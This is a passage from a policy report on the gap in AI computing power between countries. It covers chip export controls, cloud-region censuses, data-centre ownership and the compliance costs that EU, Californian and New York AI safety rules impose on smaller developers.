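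None of these figures shows what would have happened without the controls. With as many chips as they wanted, Chinese companies might have caught up or moved ahead. DeepSeek's success shows the weakness of the early controls as well as the skill of its engineers. Abiri reports that DeepSeek trained R1 on Nvidia's H800 chips for about $6 million, although the whole project probably cost much more. Nvidia had designed the H800 to comply with the 2022 controls, and Washington did not restrict it until 2023.

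Other evidence suggests that chips got past the controls and that Chinese developers depended on them. AI Frontiers reports that Chinese companies trained 100 of 103 models on American hardware in 2024, and that smugglers brought in tens to hundreds of thousands of chips that year. Johnson describes $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, a Chinese company that may have sent some of the chips to China.

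The controls have probably limited how much AI Chinese companies can run more than how good their best models are. That limit still matters, because the same chips determine how many customers a company can serve and how many experiments its researchers can try.

### China's draft controls

Countries that cannot get American models or chips have often turned to China, which is now preparing its own export controls. In October 2026 the Chinese government proposed restricting exports of 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, AsiaOne reported. The draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas, but foreigners could still use them through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology could still be exported freely and that one aim was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk reported that companies must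 register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

The draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or research papers, and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. A Kenyan company that has downloaded a Kimi model would therefore not lose access to it. Access to future releases is less certain, because Beijing could refuse even a simplified licence. Defenders of a concentrated lead might welcome such refusals.

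### How long a lead can last

Abiri's main objection to pursuing a lead is that the lead will not last. Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the idea that a country should drop safety rules to win the AI race and restore them afterwards. This idea makes sense only if the extra speed produces a lasting lead, safety rules slow developers significantly, and arriving first adds more security than hasty deployment takes away. Abiri rejects all three claims and concludes that countries would be accepting permanent risks for temporary benefits.

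The steady fall in the training compute that a given ability requires also limits what chip controls can achieve. CNAS cites an estimate that this requirement halves every eight months. If a leader has *r* times as much compute as a follower whose own supply stays constant, the follower can match the leader's current model after

**delay = 8 months × log₂ *r*.**

A tenfold advantage gives a delay of about 27 months, and a hundredfold advantage about 53. Each doubling of the advantage adds only eight months.

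The lag of three to four months is far shorter than the 27 months expected from a tenfold advantage. One reason is that a follower also gains chips over time and can devote a larger share of them to a single training run. It can also rent chips abroad, read published research and train its model on a leading model's answers (distillation). Chip controls alone are therefore unlikely to produce a two-year lead.

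Supporters of a lead can reply that they do not want to give up regulation. Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose common rules on transparency and outside testing for major developers. Abiri's criticism applies much more strongly to people who would abandon safety rules to gain a lead than to people who would use a lead to follow those rules. Even a three-month lead has some value, especially in cybersecurity, where defenders can repair flaws quickly.

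### Rival supply chains

Excluding countries can also encourage competitors. Critics of the diffusion rule feared that other suppliers would fill the gap and eventually match American technology, according to Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy thought the danger would be greatest if Washington restricted its allies too. Japan and the Netherlands might then stop helping keep chip-making equipment from China, and countries without American chips would have a strong reason to support Chinese production.

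David Sacks said in late 2025 that this was already happening, with China exporting Huawei chips and DeepSeek models to the Global South. According to AI Frontiers, however, Huawei was not yet exporting AI chips and was unlikely to do so until it could meet demand at home. The controls did not create China's ambitions either. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that China has put more than $150 billion into its chip industry since 2014, eight years before the United States restricted AI chips. The objection is therefore weak for the next year or two but stronger over a decade, because Chinese factories may have caught up by then.

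A rival supply chain could narrow the divide for countries that are not part of the race, even though defenders of an American lead would consider it a failure. If Huawei had chips to spare, a Kenyan ministry could compare two offers and would be less exposed to a decision in Washington.

### The leader's own power

A concentrated lead also gives the leader power over other countries. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare countries that host AI infrastructure to OPEC's oil exporters, whose influence comes partly from their ability to withhold supply. They acknowledge that AI could concentrate power in ways that undermine democratic accountability, and that a country dependent on foreign compute might lose access to it in a crisis.

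The leader may also use its position for purposes unrelated to safety. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy list concessions that Washington could demand in return for chips, including lower tariffs, more military spending and looser regulation of American technology companies. They suggest asking India to replace Russian oil and gas with American supplies. A government that weakened its AI rules to obtain chips would reduce the safety that the policy was meant to protect.

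Supporters reply that some country will lead anyway, and that a democracy with a free press and independent courts would be a better leader than a dictatorship. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say that democracies need to stay ahead but do not need a monopoly. The coalition they propose would give its members some power over the United States, which needs chip-making equipment from Japan and the Netherlands and advanced chips from Taiwan. Most developing countries have no comparable leverage.

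Even the allies' influence would depend on the size of the lead. A longer lead would give developers more time for safety work, but it could also leave other countries less able to hold the leader to its promises.

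## How large the gap in computing power is, and which way it is moving

Nobody has a complete count of the world's AI chips. Cloud companies treat the numbers as trade secrets, some governments say little about their supercomputers, and no common reporting standard exists, according to the World Bank's *Compute*, a chapter of its 2025 report on digital progress. Researchers therefore measure what they can see, such as the number of places that rent out AI chips, the electrical capacity of data centres or the speed of known supercomputers. Their estimates of the United States' share of the world total range from a fifth to more than half, depending on the method.

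### Compute North, South and Desert

The best-known count covers cloud regions, clusters of connected data centres that a cloud company usually names after a nearby city. Customers who rent AI chips must choose a region, so the companies' websites show which chips they offer where. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins used these listings for the first census of rentable AI compute, *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024). In October 2023 they checked which of five Nvidia chips were available in each of 187 regions belonging to three American and three Chinese companies.

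They found at least one of the chips in 101 regions across 30 countries. China had 27 of these regions and the United States 22, almost as many as the other 28 countries put together. The census then sorted countries by their best chip:

- **Compute North:** 17 countries offered the A100, from 2020, or the H100, from 2023, which developers can use to train advanced models. Apart from China, India was the only one in the Global South.
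- **Compute South:** 13 countries offered nothing better than the V100, from 2017. It can run finished models but may be too slow to train large ones.
- **Compute Desert:** Every other country had no AI chips for rent from the six companies.

South Africa, which was in the Compute South, was the only African country outside the Desert. Some rich countries were also in the Desert, including Norway and the United Arab Emirates. Less than two years later, the UAE had a deal for 500,000 advanced chips a year, which shows how quickly a rich country can leave the Desert.

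Lehdonvirta and colleagues were mainly interested in who can regulate AI. A government can send inspectors into a data centre on its own territory, or require an audit before anyone trains a model there, but a government in the Desert has to ask another state to do so. The census measures quantity poorly, because a region with a few hundred H100s counts the same as one with a hundred thousand. It also left out Google's own AI chips and the private clusters of companies such as Meta.

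The researchers asked ten experts, three of them from large cloud companies, how many chips each region had. None gave a figure, but they generally agreed that American regions probably had more of any given type of chip than regions elsewhere. Counting chips instead of regions would therefore probably show a larger American lead.

### The 2025 census

*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) repeated the census with three European companies added. The nine companies it covered had about 70% of the world market. The table shows the main results, as reported in ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, beside those of the first census.

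| | October 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies covered | 6 | 9 |
| Cloud regions | 187 | 225 |
| Regions with AI chips | 101 | 132 |
| Countries with AI chips | 30 | 33 |
| Countries with chips suited to training | 17 | 24 |
| AI regions in the United States | 22 | 26 |
| AI regions in China | 27 | 22 |
| AI regions in the European Union | 11 | 27 |

On these figures, the United States and China's combined share of AI regions fell from 49% to 36%. Part of the change could come from covering more companies. However, The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI* reports that European companies ran only six AI regions in all, so they can account for at most six of the EU's 16 additional regions.

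AI chips spread much less beyond rich countries. In 2023, Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Peru each had one region with AI chips, all of them V100s. By 2025, Brazil was the only South American country still counted as having AI chips. The other three may have lost theirs, or the researchers may have stopped counting the V100, which was by then eight years old. South Africa was still the only African country with AI chips.

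The rise from 17 to 24 countries with training chips may also overstate how much the countries behind are catching up. The OECD, which now automates a similar count, sorts chips into tiers by what they can do. The OECD's *AI compute* places the A100 in the same top tier as the B300, a chip several years newer. A country can therefore enter the top tier with old chips and stay there while the leaders move on to much faster ones.

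### What capacity figures add

Measures of capacity account for the size of each site, though each measure leaves something out. The World Bank compares several of them.

| Measure | US share | Developing countries other than China | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure internet servers, 2024 | 50% | 7% | Whether the servers have AI chips |
| Capacity of the 500 fastest listed supercomputers, June 2025 | About 50% | 1% | Most companies' AI clusters, and unreported Chinese machines |
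| Electrical capacity of co-location data centres, which rent space to other firms, June 2025 | Nearly 40% | 16% | Whether they have AI chips, and data centres that companies build for themselves |

The World Bank acknowledges that China's 2% share of listed supercomputing capacity is probably an underestimate. Epoch AI, whose national shares Gomes also uses, measures computing power more directly by adding up the performance of known AI supercomputers. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* cites Epoch's 2025 figures to show that 90% of the computing power for frontier AI is in the United States and China, with more than half in the United States alone. But only 20% of the AI regions in the 2025 census were American.

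The gap is even wider by income. In June 2025, high-income countries had 77% of the world's co-location capacity, upper-middle-income countries had 18% and lower-middle-income countries had 5%. Low-income countries, where 9% of the world's people live, had less than 0.1%.

A country without data centres can still get access to computing power by renting it from abroad, but American trade figures suggest that the poorest countries hardly do so. In 2023 high-income countries bought 84% of American exports of cloud computing and data storage, lower-middle-income countries 2% and low-income countries roughly none. The figures may miss a good deal of foreign business, because they leave out small trade flows and the total of $8.3 billion equalled only 4% of the revenue of the three largest American cloud companies.

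### Who owns the data centres and designs the chips

Hawkins and colleagues divide "compute sovereignty" into three questions: how much AI compute a country has on its territory, which countries' companies own the data centres, and which countries' companies designed the chips. South Africa has AI compute on its territory, but all the companies in the census are American, Chinese or European, and most of the chips they use are Nvidia's.

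American companies ran 87 of the 132 AI regions in the 2025 census, and Chinese companies ran 39. Only 26 of the regions were in the United States, so at least 61 of the American-run ones were abroad. ITPro reports that only the United States, China and a handful of European countries had AI data centres run by their own companies. The census would have missed a small local provider, so this finding applies only to the large cloud companies.

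*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) uses a wider sample of data centres outside the United States, drawn from news reports, government announcements and industry sources. By late 2024 it included 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these accounted for 48% of the total value because they included many of the largest. Among projects whose descriptions mentioned AI, the American share of value was 56%.

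Richardson and colleagues could not identify an operator for 36% of the total value, so the American share of the sample could be anywhere between 48% and 84%. They found that Chinese companies run projects worth 5% of the total, but consider this figure too low because China discloses little. They also used investment as a stand-in for computing power, although building costs differ between countries and some projects will never open.

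Richardson and colleagues cite an estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. If American companies also ran 48% of the capacity elsewhere, they would control roughly 76% of the total (54 + 0.48 × 46). The real figure may be lower because the sample probably misses many Chinese data centres.

Foreign ownership has legal consequences. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, lets US law enforcement demand data from American companies wherever they store it. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that the United States and China have shown they are willing to decide which countries may use frontier systems, and that only a handful of states can feasibly build a complete national alternative. It suggests that smaller countries concentrate on being able to run models themselves, negotiate guarantees of access and pool computing power with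 their neighbours.

A country can also own computers located abroad. Since 2017 Estonia has kept backups of important public data on its own machines in Luxembourg. Luxembourg gives the site the same legal protection as an embassy. A similar arrangement could give a small country with unreliable electricity more control than a local data centre run by Amazon.

Many governments are trying to build their own capacity. The CNAS index had grown to 185 government-backed AI projects by its August 2026 update, and governments announced more infrastructure projects in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024. More than three fifths of the projects had a disclosed foreign partner, and four fifths of those involved an American company. Nvidia supplied the chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects.

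Government investment is as concentrated as the chips. Ten countries account for about 90% of the investment that governments have disclosed, and the UAE and Japan account for nearly two thirds. Abu Dhabi's cloud for government and regulated industries has a budget of $3.54 billion. The University of Cape Town has about $4.2 million for a shared computing centre that it hopes will serve 300 researchers at five or more institutions by its third year. National spending on "sovereign" AI may therefore narrow the gap between the United States and a few rich countries while widening the gap between those countries and everyone else.

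### Relative and absolute gaps

The relative and absolute gaps are especially likely to move in opposite directions when the follower starts with very little. If a leader's compute grows from 100 units to 400 while a follower's grows from 1 to 8, the relative gap halves from a ratio of 100 to 50, but the absolute gap rises from 99 units to 392.

A follower that grows by a larger factor than the leader narrows the relative gap, but it narrows the absolute gap only if it adds more units than the leader, which is far harder from a low base. Here the leader adds 300 units, so the follower would have to grow more than 301-fold to narrow the absolute gap.

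A follower can therefore be catching up even while the absolute gap grows. If the leader kept quadrupling and the follower kept growing eightfold, they would draw level after log₂ 100, or about 6.6, rounds of growth, but the absolute gap would widen for the first six.

Few data series on compute allow the same comparison over time. The table uses the two censuses and two other sources. S&P Global's *Hyperscalers continue global data center expansion despite geopolitical tensions* (2026) counts the cloud regions of six large companies, whether or not those regions have AI chips. The World Bank gives shares of cloud exports, which the table shows with the world total for 2016 set at 100.

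| Series | Leader | Follower | Relative gap | Absolute gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud regions, 2023 to January 2026 | Rest of the world: 207 to 221 | Latin America: 8 to 17 | 26 to 13 | 199 to 204 |
| Cloud exports, 2016 to 2021 | United States: 87 to 145 | China: 1 to 10 | 87 to 15 | 86 to 135 |
| AI cloud regions, 2023 to 2025 | United States: 22 to 26 | European Union: 11 to 27 | 2 to about 1 | 11 to −1 |
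| AI cloud regions, 2023 to 2025 | United States: 22 to 26 | Kenya: 0 to 0 | Undefined | 22 to 26 |

Some of these numbers are approximate. S&amp;P Global reports a world total of 238 regions after 15 openings in 2025 and eight in 2024, which implies about 215 at the end of 2023. If its figure of eight for Latin America dates from earlier in 2023, the absolute gap grew by more than the table shows. The export figures come from rounded shares and the World Bank's statement that Chinese exports grew tenfold.

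Latin America and China both narrowed the gap in relative terms, but it widened in absolute terms. The EU caught up on both measures, at least in the number of cloud regions. Kenya started with none and still has none, so its absolute gap with the United States grew by exactly the number the United States added. Most countries are in the same position. Kenya's may change soon, since Oracle plans to open one cloud region there and two in Morocco, which would be the first in Africa outside South Africa, but a cloud region does not necessarily have AI chips.

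None of these series counts chips. If new American regions are much larger than new Latin American ones, the relative gap in compute could have grown even though the relative gap in regions halved. The evidence that the absolute gap is widening is much stronger than the evidence on how the relative gap is changing.

The ratio of the leader's computing power to the follower's is more informative for comparing the quality of their models. If the compute needed to reach a given level of quality keeps halving every eight months, each halving of the ratio brings the follower eight months closer to the leader, whatever the absolute gap. The absolute gap matters more for how much AI each side can run.

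A health ministry that needs four servers to run a translation service for its clinics may only need to know whether it can get them, without either comparison. It could be much better off than five years ago even if both gaps had grown.

### Lokshin's model of trade in compute

Some energy-rich developing countries hope to narrow the gap by selling computing power abroad. Armenia, for example, is installing 50,000 GPUs in a $4 billion project. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, a World Bank working paper (Lokshin, 2026), tests whether cheap electricity is enough to make this strategy work.

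Lokshin's model covers 85 countries, each of which can produce compute and sell it to the others. Buyers compare the full cost of each supplier, which includes production, network delays and a "sovereignty premium", an extra cost that represents distrust of the supplier's country. The model corrects for energy subsidies, which would otherwise make some countries look cheaper than they are.

The cost of producing computing power differs by only 12 to 20% between countries, because chips and other hardware make up about 90% of it and sell for roughly the same price everywhere. Even free electricity would save a typical producer no more than about a tenth of its costs.

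Such a small advantage is easy to lose. Suppose a German company can rent a GPU at home for $2.00 an hour or in Kyrgyzstan for $1.76, 12% less. If doubts about Kyrgyz data law lead the company to add 15% to the Kyrgyz price, that price becomes $2.02 and the company rents at home. Kyrgyzstan is the cheapest potential producer in the model, yet it has only 5 megawatts of data-centre capacity and almost no foreign investment in it. Malaysia, India and Brazil attract the most investment among developing economies, although their costs are only average.

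The cost of capital matters more than the cost of electricity. Lokshin estimates that a local company in a developing country pays an extra $0.29 per GPU-hour if its capital costs ten percentage points more than a large Western cloud company's. That is about four times the spread in electricity costs among the 20 cheapest producers. A simple calculation gives a similar figure. An extra ten per cent a year on a $30,000 chip is $3,000, or $0.34 an hour, and the charge falls as the company pays off the chip.

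Lokshin concludes that developing countries need enforceable data rules, stable regulation, dependable power contracts, cheaper finance and good relations with buyers. This complicates the critics' view that regulation burdens countries that are behind, because a government with no credible data law may find it harder to attract a data centre than one with a strict law. However, this evidence concerns rules on data and investment, and does not show that requiring tests of AI models would attract investors. *The Economics of Cloud Infrastructure* (Charlita De Freitas, Kerf and colleagues, 2026) also finds that skilled workers, low risk and limited regulatory friction give a country an advantage in cloud services, so companies may want few rules as well as stable ones.

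The conclusion depends on how large the sovereignty premium is. The premium would matter less to a company training a model on public text than to a bank handling customer records. The assumption that chips sell at a world price also fails for countries that cannot import them freely.

Electricity shortages in rich countries could strengthen the case for building data centres elsewhere. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) forecasts that data centres' electricity demand will quadruple by 2035, with much of the growth planned for the United States and Europe, where slow grid connections are already delaying projects. Centres used for training can go wherever power and land are available, as GZERO Media (2026) explains using the example of Trinidad and Tobago, but centres that answer users' requests need to be near those users.

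The attraction here is speed rather than cheap power. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, a three-month delay costs an American data centre just under 2% of its lifetime value. If the loss grew steadily, connecting a data centre a year sooner would be worth nearly 8% of that value, which is large compared with cost differences of 12 to 20%. A country offering faster connection would still need buyers who trusted it.

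### Compute and use

People can use AI without living near the chips, so the gap in use is much smaller than the gap in compute. Brookings cites a Microsoft estimate that the share of working-age people using AI tools in late 2025 was 1.75 times as high in the Global North as in the Global South, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. This single estimate cannot show whether the gap is growing or shrinking, and it counts someone who tries a chatbot once the same as someone who depends on one at work.

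The World Bank advises countries to adopt AI before trying to advance it. The case for catching up through use in this way is that a country can benefit from a model that someone else paid to train. Grigorian (2026), in *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, published by the Center for Global Development, an American think tank, gives a budgetary reason for the same order. Many developing countries already have high public debt, and their governments often have a poor idea of what AI industrial policies will eventually cost. Grigorian argues that these countries can still improve governance and the conditions for businesses to use AI productively.

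Other work from the Center for Global Development argues that the debate focuses too much on new infrastructure in Africa, which takes years to bring benefits, and too little on text messages and voice calls. A farmer with a basic phone could call a number and ask an AI system a question. The system would run in a distant data centre, so the service would not narrow the country's compute gap. Because models handle some languages poorly, the proposal is to start with voice services in widely supported languages and fund work on the others in the meantime.

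Proenca (2026), in *How to accelerate catch-up growth after transformative AI*, is less optimistic about relying on AI use. If AI becomes powerful enough to drive growth through robots and other machines, the owners of those machines will get rich. Proenca expects investment to flow towards rich countries. He also expects the first wave of AI for office work to help poor countries relatively little, since fewer of their people do such work. Many countries grew after 1945 by exporting goods made with cheap labour, but this would probably stop working. Proenca suggests helping local firms acquire AI-powered equipment.

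Proenca assumes this future rather than predicting it. Even if it happens, buying chips for a national data centre would be only one way to own productive machines, and perhaps a poor one for a country whose factories lack reliable power. Proenca and Grigorian disagree partly about timing. Cheap use of foreign models could raise incomes for years before owning machines became decisive, but a country that had only been a customer during those years might then be unable to afford the machines.

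New suppliers may make it easier for countries in the Global South to buy technology. Dhanani (2026) reports in *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary* that India, the Gulf states and China are expanding the technology they offer these countries.

### How much of the gap predates safety rules

Cloud computing was concentrated before there were AI safety rules. American cloud exports grew by 23% a year from 2006 to 2023. The United States supplied a steady 87% of the world's cloud exports from 2016 to 2021, before Washington restricted exports of AI chips in October 2022. The first census came 15 months before the diffusion rule and already placed most countries in the Desert.

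China is the main exception. None of its cloud regions offered the H100 in 2023, which Lehdonvirta and colleagues attribute to export controls. But the controls cannot explain why nearly every other country also had older chips than the United States. Lehdonvirta and colleagues suggest that new chips may reach American data centres first and spread later, or that cloud companies may have put their most powerful chips near the first large AI developers, which were American. Under the second explanation, the companies had little reason to build more training centres abroad, because developers elsewhere could send their training work to the United States without much loss of speed.

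If the gap exists only because chips take time to spread, other countries will catch up, but if an early advantage keeps attracting customers, the gap could last for decades. The 2025 census fits a mixture of these explanations, since older training chips reached more countries while the largest clusters remained in the United States and China.

Income accounts for much of the gap in data-centre capacity between rich and poor countries. In the World Bank's figures, high-income countries have about 18% of the world's people, 64% of its GDP and 77% of its co-location data-centre capacity. For low-income countries, the shares are 9%, 0.3% and less than 0.1%. Rich countries have at least 385 times as much capacity per person, but their GDP per person is also about 107 times as high, so they have at least 3.6 times as much capacity per dollar of GDP.

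The part of the gap that income does not explain has several likely causes. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together invested an estimated $104 billion in AI data centres in 2024, and CSIS's *An Open Door* notes that Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia are each worth roughly as much as Africa's annual GDP. Poor countries also tend to have less reliable electricity, fewer customers able to pay for cloud services and fewer engineers, some of whom leave for better jobs abroad. These problems reinforce one another, because a data centre with few customers has to charge each of them more.

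The gap in specialised computing is harder to explain by income alone. Developing countries other than China produce 19% of world GDP and have a nearly proportionate 16% of co-location capacity in ordinary data centres, but only 1% of listed supercomputing capacity. Safety rules probably did not cause this gap, since most of these countries faced no limit on importing chips when it opened. A supercomputer needs a large upfront investment and enough skilled users to keep it busy. Small research systems have difficulty providing these, even where ordinary businesses can support a data centre.

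Local opposition can also keep data centres away. Google reduced and redesigned a data centre planned for Uruguay after residents, facing a drought, objected to the water it would use. The government approved the new plan in 2024, but by early 2026 Google had removed Uruguay and five other countries from its list of upcoming cloud regions.

Safety rules did not create the gap, but they could still slow its closing. Kenya already had no cloud region in 2023, and if a future licensing rule delayed Oracle's region there by two years, Kenyan companies would spend two more years without one.

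## Whether safety rules cost smaller developers more

Safety rules could keep the gap from narrowing if their fixed costs take a larger share of small developers' budgets than of large ones'. Safety work costing $10 million a year takes 0.1% of a $10 billion budget and 20% of a $50 million one, but a company below a law's threshold pays nothing to comply.

Part of the cost usually grows with the company, because a developer that releases ten models has more to test than one that releases a single model. If *F* is the fixed part of the yearly cost, *B* the company's budget and *v* the part that rises in step with the budget, then

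**share of budget spent on compliance = *F* ÷ *B* + *v*.**

If complying with a safety law had a fixed cost of $2 million and a variable cost of 1% of a company's budget, a company with a $10 billion budget would spend 1.02% of it on compliance, and one with a $50 million budget would spend 5%. Only the fixed cost puts the smaller company at a disadvantage, and only if the law applies to that company.

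### Who the laws cover

The EU's AI Act has the widest reach. It requires providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks, to document the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text.

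The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", meaning that it could do serious harm across the EU market. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The provider may argue that its model is less capable than its training compute suggests, and the Commission may apply the same label to an equally capable model trained with less compute.

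A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. Its transparency and copyright chapters apply to all providers, while its safety chapter applies only to those whose models pose systemic risk. Companies that do not sign, such as Meta, must persuade the Commission that their own methods are adequate. Following the code may be cheaper for a small company, because it can use a ready-made list instead of paying lawyers to defend an alternative.

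The EU sets its compute thresholds without regard to a company's revenue. The main exemption is for open-source models below the systemic-risk level. Their providers need not prepare the technical documentation or, if they are outside the EU, appoint a representative there, but they still need a copyright policy and a training-data summary. To qualify, the developer must publish the model's parameters under a licence that allows free use and modification, and must not charge for the model.

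California and New York regulate far fewer companies. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, after the governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, according to Goodwin (2025). New York's RAISE Act, which the state amended to resemble SB 53, takes effect in January 2027. Both laws define a frontier developer as one that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A "large" frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including that of companies under common control.

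Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model, including details such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments and normally report every three months on the risks of using their models internally. They must describe how they use outside evaluators, but neither state's law requires an outside audit.

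The text on the New York State Senate website also requires large developers to share the cost of running the state's oversight office, and it exempts accredited New York universities doing academic research. Smaller developers have duties too, but in both states only large developers face fines for breaking the transparency rules.

| Developer | Duties in the EU | Duties in California and New York |
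|---|---|---|
| Adapts another company's model, using no more than a third of its training compute | None as a model provider | None |
| Trains a model with 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP | Documentation, copyright policy and training-data summary | None |
| Trains a model with 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP | The same, plus testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security | None |
| Trains a model above 10²⁶ FLOP, with revenue of $500 million or less | As above | A short report on each model, incident reports and truthful statements |
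| Trains a model above 10²⁶ FLOP, with revenue over $500 million | As above | The same, plus a safety framework, risk summaries and regular reports on internal use |

The cost of computing shows which companies could reach the thresholds. If an accelerator performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and rents for $3 an hour, 10²³ operations cost about $83,000, 10²⁵ about $8.3 million and 10²⁶ about $83 million. The total cost is higher because a developer also pays for idle chip time, staff, data and failed experiments.

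The EU's lower threshold is therefore the only one that a university or small start-up is likely to cross. PPC Land reports that the Commission illustrated that threshold with eight models that have 0.6 to 3.8 billion parameters and took between 7.5 × 10²² and 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP to train. Models of that size can run on a laptop.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. The accord originally had no deadlines. In December the White House announced that each company would form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and publish a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December.

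The companies also promised to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and to aim for a meeting of an independent board committee by then. However, Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The accord costs smaller developers nothing directly, and its six signatories take on an expense that their smaller rivals do not. That could change if the accord became law, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering this. An auditor that costs Google a trivial amount could be a serious expense for a company with 40 employees, so a binding version would need to take company size into account to avoid this problem.

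### Estimates of the cost

Belfield argues that compliance would be a small fraction of the cost of developing a frontier model. Companies that can afford the compute can probably also afford to comply, and they do such training runs only once or twice a year. They already assess risks when planning a run, so sharing the assessment with a government should add little cost.

The figures above make this plausible for the largest developers. A $10 million programme would cost a company above the $500 million revenue threshold at most 2% of its revenue. It would equal 12% of the $83 million minimum cost of a 10²⁶-operation training run, but the run is only part of such a company's spending.

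Belfield's argument is weaker at the EU's lower threshold. If a start-up spent $83,000 on computing and $20,000 on legal advice about copyright and documentation, the advice would equal 24% of its computing bill. A funded start-up could pay that, but a university group working from a grant might have no budget for a lawyer.

The best-known published estimates concern the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit. These rules apply to particular uses of AI, regardless of how much compute went into the model. For a high-risk system that cost €170,000 to develop, the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment estimated the cost of meeting the requirements at €6,000 to €7,000 and of verifying compliance at €3,000 to €7,500. Together these come to between 5% and 9% of the development cost.

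Benjamin Mueller gave a far higher estimate in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021), written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank generally critical of technology regulation. He estimated that a company with €10 million in turnover could pay up to €400,000 to deploy one high-risk system. Most of the difference came from the cost of a quality management system, a set of company-wide procedures for checking products. A study for the Commission, led by the Centre for European Policy Studies, had estimated that setting one up would cost €193,000 to €330,000.

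That study's researchers objected that many companies already have such procedures and that most AI systems are not high-risk. The first point is reasonable for a medical-device maker, which has needed a quality system for years. It applies much less to a new software company, and new companies are more likely to be small. The two estimates therefore differ mainly in how many companies would have to pay a large fixed cost. Both were forecasts made before the Act was final.

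Many complaints from small companies concern these high-risk rules. The trade group ACT (2026) told the Commission that its members considered the rules disproportionate for small companies. The EU responded with the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the high-risk deadlines and, according to CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union*, extended several concessions for small and medium-sized companies to somewhat larger companies. The law firm DLA Piper notes that the rules on general-purpose models remain in place.

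Delay can cost more than paperwork. If a start-up spends $4 million a month and has to wait three months for permission to release its only product, the wait costs it $12 million. A large company can rely on income from its other products while it waits. The European, Californian and New York rules described here do not require permission before release. Belfield's proposal could eventually require approval for both frontier training runs and the release of risky models. The estimate that compliance costs little is therefore more reliable for today's reporting duties than for a system of approvals.

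### How a fixed threshold ages

A threshold that spares small developers now may not spare them for long. If a developer's largest training run uses *C* operations and grows by a factor of *g* each year, it reaches a threshold *T* after

**years = log(*T* ÷ *C*) ÷ log *g*.**

A developer that uses 10²⁵ FLOP and increases its compute fourfold each year reaches 10²⁶ FLOP in about 1.7 years. At the same growth rate, a developer starting at 10²⁴ takes about 3.3 years, and one starting at 10²³ takes about five.

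A developer may reach the legal compute threshold without getting any closer to the frontier. Suppose the leader trains with 10²⁶ operations and a follower with 10²⁵, and both increase their compute fourfold a year. When the follower reaches 10²⁶, the leader will have reached 10²⁷. The follower still has a tenth of the leader's compute, but it now legally counts as a frontier developer. Ball (2025) warns in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that fixed thresholds will come to cover smaller companies that may be unable to comply.

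This has already begun in the EU. Belfield estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice the systemic-risk threshold. By 2025 the largest runs had probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP. A well-funded start-up could now afford to match GPT-4's training compute, which would cost about $17 million in chip time at the rates used above, or perhaps two or three times as much in practice.

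A fixed compute threshold also covers a smaller share of dangerous models as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP now would take only 10²⁵ in about two years, and developers could build a model with the same dangerous skill without coming under the Californian or New York law.

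Fixing these problems requires moving the threshold in opposite directions. A legislature should keep raising it to regulate only the leading developers, or keep lowering it to cover every model above a certain level of danger. Raising the threshold makes sense if the main danger comes from new abilities, since these are likely to appear first in the largest models. It makes less sense for a known danger, such as help with designing a pathogen, which is just as harmful when it comes from a smaller company's model.

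Ball also points out that many thresholds missed early reasoning models. These models were plainly at the frontier, and developers made them by giving an existing model a lot of extra training on problems with checkable answers. California and New York have since closed part of this gap by counting the compute used for such later training, but they don't count compute used for inference.

### Raising thresholds and testing revenue

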